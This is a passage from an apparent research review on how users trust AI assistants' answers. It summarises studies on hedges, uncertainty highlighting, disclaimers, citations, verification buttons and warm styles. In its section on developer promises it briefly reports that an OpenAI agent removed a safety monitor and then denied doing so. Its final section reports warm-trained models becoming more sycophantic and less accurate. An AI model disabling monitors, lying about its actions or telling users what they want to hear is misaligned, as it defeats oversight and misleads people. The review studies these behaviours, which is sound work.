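| Impersonal group, reply without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
| Impersonal group, reply with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |

Hedges lowered agreement with wrong replies more than with right ones, so people seem to have become slightly better at telling them apart. The improvements were small, at three to five points, and Kim and colleagues present this breakdown as exploratory. The hedges were placed at random, so they could not themselves show which replies were wrong. They probably helped by prompting people to look for evidence elsewhere. In the first-person group, people said they had used their own web search for 34% of hedged replies and 23% of the others.

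The value of such a reminder depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Half the replies in this experiment were wrong, so people lost little by doubting them. Suppose instead that an assistant answers 90 of 100 such questions correctly and people respond at the rates in the table. If it hedged every reply instead of none, its users would be worse off. The number of right answers would fall from about 87 to about 85 in the first-person group, and from about 89 to about 80 in the impersonal group.

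Hedging only the wrong replies would be better, but it would still help little if people responded as they did here. First-person hedges raised the share of wrong replies that people rejected from 44% to 52%. If ten of 100 replies were wrong, hedging exactly those ten would lead the user to reject about one more of them. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, wording that matched the model's confidence didn't improve people's own answers either.

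It is unclear whether first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group with no hedges, but a direct comparison between the two kinds of hedge found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. People may interpret the two kinds differently. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. A few people in the two groups thought the system was avoiding liability or trying to seem human, a belief that gives them little reason to check the answer.

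First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. People who saw them averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale of willingness, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges. A company competing for users therefore has a commercial reason to leave out hedges, even warranted ones.

### Marking the doubtful parts of a long answer

A single hedge is of limited use in a reply with 20 claims, because the reader has to work out which claim it applies to. Marking the doubtful claims would let readers check only those. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a way to estimate uncertainty for separate parts of a text, warns that readers may then assume somebody has checked the unmarked parts. This risk is greatest for errors the model makes every time, because comparing repeated answers can't reveal them.

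In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three ways of showing uncertainty in a reply. They gave 192 people eight medical questions like those in Kim and colleagues' study, with replies from a small version of GPT-4o that were correct for four of the questions. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole reply. Another saw the argument as a diagram with a score for each step. A third saw the reply with words shaded red according to how low a probability the model had assigned them, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

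| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right replies | Agreed with wrong replies | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| The whole reply | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

None of the marks helped people tell right replies from wrong ones or made their final answers more accurate. Shading the words made people agree about six percentage points more often with both right and wrong replies, so showing doubt raised trust. Perhaps people took the unshaded words as confirmed. The whole-reply score made a smaller difference, which may be due to chance. The marks were also only weakly linked to accuracy, because the probability of a word is a poor guide to the truth of a claim, and because Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept replies in which the model was confident and wrong.

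People who saw scores for each step opened the reply's links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no marks, and they also searched the web less. The researchers suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability from it. If so, people were replacing outside evidence with the model's ratings of its own reply. Their answers were no more accurate as a result. Results with highlighting vary across studies. Warren and colleagues cite a trial in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more right answers.

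Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, studied what users do after seeing an uncertainty mark. Their system lists the most doubtful points in a long reply in order of priority, explains what might be wrong with each (two places confused, say, or a date that conflicts with an earlier one) and suggests how to check it. They compared it with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Eighteen people used both displays, with a different AI-written text containing errors for each display. They could check only five statements per text before passing it on to an imaginary teammate.

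With the simple labels, people wasted an average of 1.75 of their five checks on statements that contained no error. With U-Lens, they wasted 0.13 and finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Both displays used the same method to estimate whether a statement was supported, so much of the improvement probably came from showing people where to look and what to ask. U-Lens also examined smaller pieces of text and looked for contradictions between them, which may have made its marks more informative.

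U-Lens directed people to errors well, but it was not clearly better than the simple labels at helping them recognise an error. Their verdicts on the statements they checked were correct 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the simple labels, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a study. Nearly all the statements they checked with U-Lens were wrong, so in about a quarter of cases they checked a false statement, often with a Wikipedia page open, and still did not reach the right verdict.

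Several participants worried about errors that U-Lens had not marked. One said of an unmarked false sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Someone reading the text with no marks at all might have found the error by chance. The results of Mei and colleagues cover only the five statements that people chose to check, so they can't show whether people missed more errors elsewhere.

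## What do warnings and disclosures about the system change?

Developers usually display a warning near the chat window that the assistant can make mistakes. The warning is the same under every answer, so it can't point users to a specific doubtful claim, as a mark on that claim might. It is a disclosure, meaning information about the system as a whole. A company can also disclose how often the system is wrong, that the speaker is an AI, and whose commercial interests may shape the answer. A rational user should draw a different conclusion from each of these disclosures.

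### A warning that never changes

The woman with the toothache sees the same warning under a limit of 4 grams as she would have seen under a limit of 6, so it can't help her tell which limit is correct. She learns nothing from the warning if she already expected ten errors in 100 answers. It should change her mind only if she had thought the assistant more reliable than it is, and then it gives her a reason to doubt every answer.

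A published error rate is more useful than a general warning because someone asking about a medicine can weigh it against the harm a mistake would do and decide whether to ring the pharmacist. But a single rate, like the warning, is the same for every answer, so separate rates for common and rare medicines would be more useful still.

A constant warning might still help by reminding people to look for errors they can find. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this on 400 people recruited online. Each answered two hard logic questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars. They answered alone, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had randomly made good or bad. They earned a small bonus for accuracy.

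One group saw the plain advice. A second saw it with a fixed disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw it with words shaded red or pink if the model had given them a low probability. A fourth saw it without the direct answer, so they had to work out which option an argument supported or do the last step of a calculation themselves.

The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, advice counts as good if it would have improved the person's estimate, and following it means moving more than halfway towards it.

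| | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: followed bad advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Shaded words | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer reduced both overreliance and underreliance, and the gap between good and bad advice grew from 10 points to 27. Shading and withholding the answer also reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to follow less of the good advice. On the jars, no intervention clearly helped people tell good advice from bad.

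A sentence that is the same under good and bad advice can't have helped people tell which was which, so any gain must have come from their own thinking. That would explain the difference between the tasks. Someone who doubts an argument can reread the question and look for the flaw, but someone who doubts an estimate of the beans in a jar can't count the ones hidden in the middle. The woman with the toothache can't check what she was told either until she finds the leaflet.

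The evidence for the disclaimer is weak, however. Bo and colleagues made 36 comparisons between the plain advice and the alternatives. If none of the alternatives worked, about two comparisons would still be statistically significant by chance. Eight were significant, and the disclaimer's improvement on the logic questions was the weakest of the eight (p = 0.04). The disclaimer group's final answers were not significantly more accurate. Across all the groups, people got 46% of the logic questions right after seeing the advice. They would have got about 50% right by adopting every suggestion, and 62% if they had always chosen correctly between the advice and their own answer.

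The disclaimer at least added little to the time people spent on the advice. Shading took longer to read, and withholding the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the jar advice, relative to their first estimate. Shading also made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

Half the advice in this trial was bad, which makes caution look more useful than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose 100 answers conflict with what users first thought, and 90 of those answers are right. At the rates in the table for logic questions, shading would lead users to reject about 13 more right answers and about two more wrong ones. The disclaimer would still help users on balance if its effect is real and lasts, but each participant saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded. They suggest that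 the effect might last longer if the warning appeared only where errors are especially common. Such a warning would be closer to a confidence signal.

### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"

A system that is wrong 20% of the time is right 80% of the time, so a rational user would respond the same way to either figure. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether people do. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue, based on whether most cells were dark or light. An AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures, and participants then judged 25 more without it. The AI was wrong on ten of the 60, all of them pictures with a narrow majority of one colour.

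In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its reliability. The second experiment, with 198 people, replaced the figures with a general warning that such systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The third, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group who read the warning but worked alone throughout. In the last two experiments, people who got no warning read only that AI can help to reduce human error.

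The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of picture on which the AI was wrong.

| | With the AI's advice | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1, no figure | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3, general warning | 32% | 15% |
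| Experiment 3, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3, warning but never any AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that companies should emphasise the risk of error. The students who read "20% wrong" did make the fewest errors, but the difference was significant only in comparison with those who read no figure, and only in the second half of the pictures with AI advice. Vicente and Matute also cite earlier experiments by Kim and Song, in which people were less willing to accept an AI's advice when they were given either figure than when they were given none, and the wording made no difference. So stating a rate may help, but it is not clear that stating it as a risk helps more.

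The first two experiments offer some evidence that a figure or a warning helps people tell right advice from wrong. People who got one followed less of the wrong advice, and in the first experiment they made no more mistakes than the others when the AI was right. However, as with the logic questions, they could check the advice themselves, here by looking at the colours. The AI's errors also followed a pattern that a wary person could learn, whereas an assistant's mistakes about medicines follow no such obvious pattern.

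In the third experiment, however, people with the warning made almost as many errors on the critical pictures while the AI was on as people without it, and eight times as many as people who worked alone. The AI did help with another kind of close case, where people working alone were wrong 13% of the time and people with the AI's advice were wrong 3% to 5% of the time. But over all 60 pictures, AI users averaged nearly four errors, with or without the warning, while people working alone averaged about two.

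Vicente and Matute still see a lasting benefit in the warning because, after the AI was switched off, the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had always worked alone, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this benefit is also uncertain.

More than 80% of the people with AI advice reported noticing errors, and on average they estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still accepted about a third of its wrong suggestions on pictures that people working alone almost always got right. Ignorance of the error rate therefore can't explain these mistakes, and they would have learned little from an accurate disclosure of it.

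### Learning that the speaker is an AI

Someone who opens ChatGPT already knows she is talking to a program, so a notice telling her this should not change her confidence in its answers. A notice matters when she can't tell who wrote a text, and how it should change her confidence depends on who else might have written it. Suppose she reads advice about a drug on a website and thinks it equally likely that a pharmacist or an AI assistant wrote it. If pharmacists are right about such advice 98% of the time and the assistant 90%, she should be 94% confident in it, and 90% confident once she learns that the assistant wrote it. But if the other possible author was a stranger on a forum who is right 70% of the time, the same notice should raise her confidence from 80% to 90%.

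A reader who trusts every AI-labelled text less is assuming that human writers are more accurate, which may be false. The label also doesn't help the reader tell true AI-written texts from false ones. It does give the reader a reason not to take an expert style as a sign of knowledge.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required this disclosure. Providers must ensure that people who deal directly with an AI system know that it is one, unless that is obvious from the circumstances. The duty matters more for a chat window on a bank's website than for a well-known assistant, and a provider can meet it without publishing an error rate. The Act sets further requirements in high-impact areas such as health and justice. Vicente and Matute explain that people who use a system in these areas are supposed to understand its reliability and risk of bias, and to oversee its decisions.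 Their third experiment gives reason to doubt that a warning is enough to make this oversight work.

### Whose interests shape the answer

Unlike a general warning, a disclosure of commercial interests bears on some answers and not others. Suppose two toothpastes are equally likely to be better for sensitive teeth, and an assistant with no stake picks the better one 80% of the time. Now suppose the maker of one brand pays the developer, and the assistant recommends that brand 95% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse. A recommendation of the sponsor's brand is now only about 61% likely to be right. A recommendation of the rival is about 89% likely to be right, because the assistant made it against its developer's interest.

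The user can reason this way only if she knows which brand paid. If she knows only that the company earns money from advertising, she has reason to be wary of product recommendations in general but can't tell which ones to distrust. She has little reason to doubt the paracetamol limit, since no advertiser would gain by changing it.

The business with an interest in the answer may not be the assistant's developer. Many companies build their own chatbots on a rented model and give it standing instructions. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), its public document on how it wants its models to behave, gives such a company's instructions priority over the user's where they conflict, within limits set by OpenAI. Users may not know that these instructions exist. OpenAI promises transparency about the important rules behind its models' behaviour in its own consumer products,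 including ChatGPT, and encourages other companies to do the same but does not require it. So a shopper who asks a retailer's chatbot for the best kettle should assume that the retailer has some say in the answer, whether or not there is a notice.

The same document lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as one of its three aims. This gives the company a reason to prevent dangerous errors about doses, but it could equally give it a reason to prefer a vague answer or a needless disclaimer where a clear answer would serve the user better.

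### What developers promise, and what outsiders can test

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, built around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value requires the model to be truthful about its knowledge, actions and uncertainty. The model should also approach questions objectively by default. A user can ask it to argue for one side, but it should not take a side merely because it expects the user to like the answer, which amounts to a promise to avoid sycophancy.

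Anthropic makes a similar commitment in its published constitution for its Claude models, where it says it wants Claude to admit uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue. Either approach could produce a well-calibrated model or fail to, so a user who wants to know whether the dose is right has no obvious reason to prefer one.

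These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and OpenAI had said the same of the version it published a year earlier. Constantin also notes that in the week before the update, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it, which is a plain failure to be truthful about what a model does. A user can infer from the promise alone that OpenAI regards honest uncertainty as a goal, but not how often a given model achieves it. The 2025 Spec gives a wrong medication dose as an example of the errors models may make, and lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm.

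Outsiders can test several of these promises with only access to the assistant. They can ask whether it is an AI and see if it admits it. They can check whether it is truthful about its uncertainty by comparing its stated confidence with its accuracy, as Michael and colleagues did. They can test its objectivity by asking the same question while professing opposite opinions and seeing whether the factual content changes. OpenAI made such testing easier in February 2025, when it released the prompts it had used to evaluate its models against the Spec. Testers also need fresh questions, because a developer can tune a model to do well on public prompts.

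Mowshowitz points out that many of the new examples in the Spec have an obvious right answer, so they give testers little guidance about hard cases. If a patient asks for a yes or no about a drug and the evidence is mixed, a tester may not be able to tell whether a one-word reply breaks the promise of honesty or keeps the promise to respect the user's wishes.

Claims about what an assistant has done are harder to check than its citations. A user can open a cited page, but usually has no record to check a claim that the assistant compared several guidelines. OpenAI also withholds its models' full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons, though it sometimes provides a summary.

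The influence of money on an assistant's answers is the hardest for outsiders to test. They can ask an assistant for hundreds of product recommendations and compare them with independent reviews, but a preference for one brand might come from a payment, a retailer's hidden instructions, or the many web pages that praise the brand. If companies disclosed their sponsors and the dates of the deals, testers could compare recommendations before and after each deal.

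## Do sources, explanations and checking tools help?

A link under an answer lets the user check it against another source, which a standing warning can't do. If the woman with the toothache opens a link under the 4-gram limit and finds the same figure in a health service's leaflet, she has evidence for that figure. But she may instead take the link as a sign of careful research and not open it. In that case, the link makes her more likely to believe the answer without giving her any information about the dose.

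Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, with a link under each. The linked pages support 85 of the right answers and two of the wrong ones. A reader who opens every link and accepts only the supported answers accepts 87, of which 85 (about 98%) are right. If the reader is instead reassured by the links and accepts all 100 answers without opening them, 90% are right, the same as with no links. Opening the links helps much less if the pages contain the same mistakes as the answers. If the pages supported eight of the ten wrong answers, a reader who checked them all would accept 93 answers, of which about 91% would be right.

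Even an unopened link can be some evidence that an answer is right, because it may show that the assistant searched the web. But an assistant that always searches puts links under its wrong answers too.

### Links as badges

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search to nine queries on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines. One group saw the answers alone, and another saw them with clickable references. The references increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them with a friend. Trust rose just as much when the researchers replaced one reference with a broken, invalid or invented one.

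This is a weaker test of gullibility than it sounds, because the researchers changed only one reference per answer, so someone could open another and find nothing wrong. They made the change in only seven of the nine answers, because Google's own references for the other two already included invented ones. The text of each answer stayed the same, so the experiment can't show whether links increase belief in right answers more than in wrong ones. The rise in trust was clear for only three of the nine queries, not including the one about vaccines.

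The group that saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers, so some people treated the references as evidence. Li and Aral also highlighted statements in green if a search found similar text, and in orange if it found contradicting text or no match. People trusted highlighted answers less, even when some of the highlighting was green. A short explanation of how AI search works, adapted from Google's own, had no effect on average.

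Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, gave people a chatbot's answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some citations were relevant and others were chosen at random, but even the random ones raised trust. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, as the researchers had predicted, reasoning that we don't monitor those we trust. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

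### How often people open sources

In surveys, people say they most often check a chatbot by looking the matter up online, but records of their behavior suggest that they don't open most links. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) installed a browser extension on the computers of 1,065 US users in January and February 2026. The extension hid the AI summaries in Google's search results from a randomly chosen subset of these users.

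When a search triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 links to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people whose summary was hidden by the extension. With the summary visible, 72% of searches led to no outside website, compared with 54% when it was hidden. These figures count clicks anywhere on the results page, so people who saw a summary opened a source cited in it in at most 28% of searches. The extension sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, where 70% of conversations led to no outside website, but this figure is less reliable because many people dropped out of the group.

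The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior by sharply reducing clicks* reports lower click rates from a user-experience study, in which people clicked links inside the summaries 7.4% of the time on desktop computers and 19% on phones.

A low rate of opening links isn't a problem if people skip only the checks that aren't worth making. People also open more links when the task requires it, as they did in the medical experiment on uncertainty marks. It would be more worrying if people opened links no more often for wrong answers than for right ones.

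### Explanations and sources compared

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after seeing an assistant's reply to each. Four of the eight replies were wrong. Some replies gave only the answer, while others added a paragraph of explanation, three links or both. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, and the researchers asked people not to search elsewhere.

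| The reply contained | Agreed with right replies | Agreed with wrong replies | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The first row looks odd because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. The changes from row to row are more informative. An explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong replies. Links helped people tell the two apart, raising agreement with right replies by about six points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by ten. Adding an explanation to the links brought agreement with wrong replies almost back to its starting level.

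In this experiment, where half the replies were wrong, people got 53% of the questions right with links alone and 48% with explanations alone. Explanations would probably help more than links if the assistant were more accurate. If 90% of its replies were right and people responded at the rates in the table, they would get 72% right with explanations and 69% with links. Once an assistant is right more than about three-quarters of the time, trusting its replies more in general helps people more than getting slightly better at telling right replies from wrong ones.

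People opened at least one link about a quarter of the times they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. They opened links under wrong replies no more often than under right ones.

People who opened a link agreed with 82% of right replies and 63% of wrong ones. Those who left the links closed agreed with 75% and 76%, so they showed no sign of telling the two apart. Opening links was associated with spending about an extra minute per question. Even with accurate pages in front of them, people still accepted most of the wrong replies. Perhaps they skimmed, or opened a page on the right subject that lacked the fact they needed.

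Opening links may not explain the whole benefit. Even people who left them closed agreed with fewer wrong replies (76%) than people who had no links (81%). Kim and colleagues suggest that the presence of sources may have encouraged slower, more careful thinking. But people also felt surer of their final answers when they had links, including when the reply was wrong.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of those for right answers did. One reply said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong replies that contradicted themselves and 83% of those that didn't. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so agreement may have been lower because those three questions were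 easier. Comparing a reply's conclusion with its own figures takes a few seconds, but it would have exposed only a quarter of these errors.

Follow-up requests to the assistant seem to help less. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them try again after asking it for more, such as sources or a step-by-step explanation. In 44 of 47 cases people gave the same answer as before, and in the other three they went from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, so in most of the cases where confidence rose, the answer was no more accurate.

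### Sources that don't fit the answer

A hedge and a source might work better together than either alone if the hedge prompts people to open the source. Sohn, Hong and Park tested this in a pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*. People saw answers to obscure quiz questions and could click a button to view the source. Half the answers began with "I'm not sure". The source supported the answer in half of all cases and was about something unrelated in the rest.

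People viewed the source for 70% of the answers with a hedge and 30% of those without. After viewing a source, they adopted 58% of the answers it supported and 16% of those it didn't. This is the desired pattern, but the study had only six participants, and its other figures are puzzling. Together, the averages imply that when people didn't open the source, they adopted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a supporting one, even though they couldn't have known which kind of source an answer had.

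A source can also support a wrong answer. This could happen in the pilot, where half the answers were wrong. Sohn and colleagues report how adoption varied with the source, but not with whether the answer was correct, so we can't tell whether checking made people more accurate.

### Offering or requiring a check

A developer could also build a check into the conversation. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested this with 477 people, who believed they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in reply, then rated how credible it was. Chance decided whether the assistant's style was more or less conversational, and which of four versions of the check each person saw:

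- no check
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that people could click to see whether evidence supported the reply
- the same kind of button, which people had to click before they could go on

People found the more conversational assistant more credible, although all its information was false. It claimed, for example, that ginger can be more effective against cancer than chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar think that a conversational style suppresses the common belief that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement.

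*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), an account from one of the researchers' universities, reports that the icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who could click one did, a much higher rate than for links in search results. A prominent button may attract more clicks than a row of links, and people testing a health product may be more inclined to try its features.

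The result for the optional button is hard to interpret because people chose whether to click. Suppose half the users are sceptical and rate the reply 3 out of 7, and the other half are trusting and rate it 5. If only the sceptics click, the clickers' average rating will be two points lower than the others', even if the check has no effect.

The fair comparison is between everyone who had the button and everyone who didn't, because people were assigned to those groups at random. In this example both groups would average 4, correctly showing no effect. If checking did lower trust by one point among the half who clicked, the group with the button would average 3.5. The required button avoids the problem because everyone in that group clicked, as long as few people quit when they reached it. Lower trust in that group than in the group with no check is much better evidence that checking reduced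 trust.

The experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues have the same weakness when they compare people who opened sources with people who didn't, because people who open links may already be more careful readers. The table shows better evidence from Kim and colleagues, who randomly assigned links to replies.

The experiment can't show that trust came to follow accuracy, even for the required button, because every reply was false and so any loss of trust was an improvement. The button might also lower trust in true replies, perhaps because being made to check something suggests that it is wrong. Testing this would require both true and false replies.

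### Checking claim by claim

A link to a whole document leaves the reader to find the relevant passage. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does some of this searching for researchers who question an assistant about scientific papers. A language model breaks the papers into short, checkable claims. The tool then breaks each answer into claims, matches them to claims and evidence in the papers, and marks any it can't match. It also shows relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out, which an ordinary citation can't do.

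In the trial, 26 NASA scientists and engineers edited two AI-written texts about plans for exploring and settling Mars. They used PaperTrail for one text and, for the other, ordinary citations that opened the quoted passage. Their trust in the language model averaged 3.68 on a seven-point scale with PaperTrail and 4.22 with ordinary citations. But they did not edit more with PaperTrail. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the finished texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations.

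So the tool changed an attitude without detectably changing reliance. Lee and See's account allows for this, since reliance also depends on workload. Participants had about 20 minutes per text, and more than half mentioned the shortage of time. One said it made them depend on the AI more and check less. The system was also slow to respond, and people rated PaperTrail as harder to use than ordinary citations (4.48 against 5.05). They might do better with practice and a faster version.

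Neither measure shows whether PaperTrail helped people find errors. The editing score counts a changed word the same whether the change corrects a mistake or introduces one, and someone who checked a sentence and found it accurate would rightly leave it unchanged. On one set of texts, the tool found 88% of the claims that human readers had marked, so a text with no warnings may still contain unsupported claims.

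### Explanations matched to the user's trust

Since explanations raise belief in both right and wrong answers, they may help more when people see them only at certain moments. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this on graduates answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from a list of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and could then change their own. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

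Trust strongly affected what people did when the AI disagreed with them. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times.

The researchers therefore had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. The supporting reasons reduced underreliance at low-trust moments by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, and the opposing reasons reduced overreliance at high-trust moments by 10% to 23%. Giving the same explanations with every answer worked less well and sometimes made people's final answers worse.

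These gains took time, because people who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering. That would add seven and a half minutes to a session if it happened on all 30 problems. The wait may explain part of the benefit, since a 10-second pause with no explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high. Falsely telling people for 10 seconds that the AI was "thinking" did not improve their decisions when trust was low.

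A further test used a real language model, a small version of Llama, with 30 people in each group. At moments of low or high trust, people's final answers were right 68% of the time with explanations that adapted to their trust and 58% without explanations. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong advice grew from about 17 points to 32, one of the larger increases in these experiments, although the groups were small. The explanations depended on the user's trust, not on whether the model's answer was right, so the gain must have come from people weighing the reasons. They could weigh reasons about school science, but perhaps not about an unfamiliar drug.

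An ordinary assistant has no measure of how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from events in the session, such as the AI's recent accuracy, and none detected low or high trust well. They also warn that a system able to make such estimates could use them to manipulate people. Participants learned the right answer after every problem, so they could base their trust on the AI's actual record, which users of an assistant seldom know.

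## Does a warm manner make answers less accurate, or more readily believed?

Liao and Sundar found that people gave false health information more credence when the assistant was more conversational. Many developers now want their assistants to seem warm, which means signalling friendliness and good intent through empathy, praise or informal language. This could mislead people in two ways. A model that learns to sound kind may also learn to avoid contradicting people, which would make its answers less accurate. Users may also take a kind manner as a sign of a reliable source and believe its answers more readily.

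Suppose the woman with the toothache writes, "I feel awful tonight. I think I can take 6 grams of paracetamol a day, is that right?" If a warm assistant agrees to comfort her, its warmth has made the answer wrong. If it gently tells her that the limit is 4 grams, the answer is correct and its warmth can only affect whether she believes it, so any extra trust would help her.

Researchers need different experiments to study the two effects. They can test whether warmth makes answers less accurate by comparing the answers of warm and ordinary models, without involving users. To test whether warmth makes answers more readily believed, they show people the same answer in two styles.

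### Training models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a warm manner makes answers less accurate in five models from 2024: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, and one model each from the Qwen and Mistral families. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each of ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned the five models on the warmer replies and checked that people rated the results as warmer.

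They gave the original and warm versions of each model the same four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on general-knowledge trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points after allowing for differences between models and tests. That is enough to change some decisions, since an assistant that was right 85% of the time would fall below the 80% needed to justify walking to the pharmacy without ringing first.

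Ibrahim and colleagues also added sentences to the questions, such as a remark about the user's mood or a wrong answer the user believed. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
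| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

A greater tendency to agree with the user probably explains only about 4 of the 11 points in the third row, because the warm models already made about 7 points more errors when users stated no belief. The original models also made more errors when users stated a false belief. Anger and happiness, unlike sadness, made no significant difference to the gap between the warm and original models.

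The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure: error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher for the warm models. The averages don't support this as a typical effect. Even for sad users and false beliefs, they barely exceed 10 points, and none comes near 30. The paper's charts show rises that large only for single models under particular conditions. The paper also reports that errors rose by about 60% on average, but this is a relative increase. A model that went from 10 errors in 100 answers to 16 would make 60% more errors, but its error rate would rise by only 6 points.

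### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out explanations other than warmth. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school arithmetic and on the multiple-choice test MMLU, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also wrote shorter replies (an average of 734 characters, compared with 877), but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

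As their most important check, the researchers trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. If the conversations or the training process had made the warm models less accurate, the cold models should have got worse too. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions.

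The comparison between warm and cold models is good evidence that the style of the replies mattered, but cold training changes a model's style too. Concise, direct replies may help a model answer test questions, so some of the difference may come from a benefit of coldness. The two versions of GPT-4o were also trained with different settings, because cold training was less stable and needed a gentler one. The smallest model, the one whose MMLU score had fallen, was not among the three models compared.

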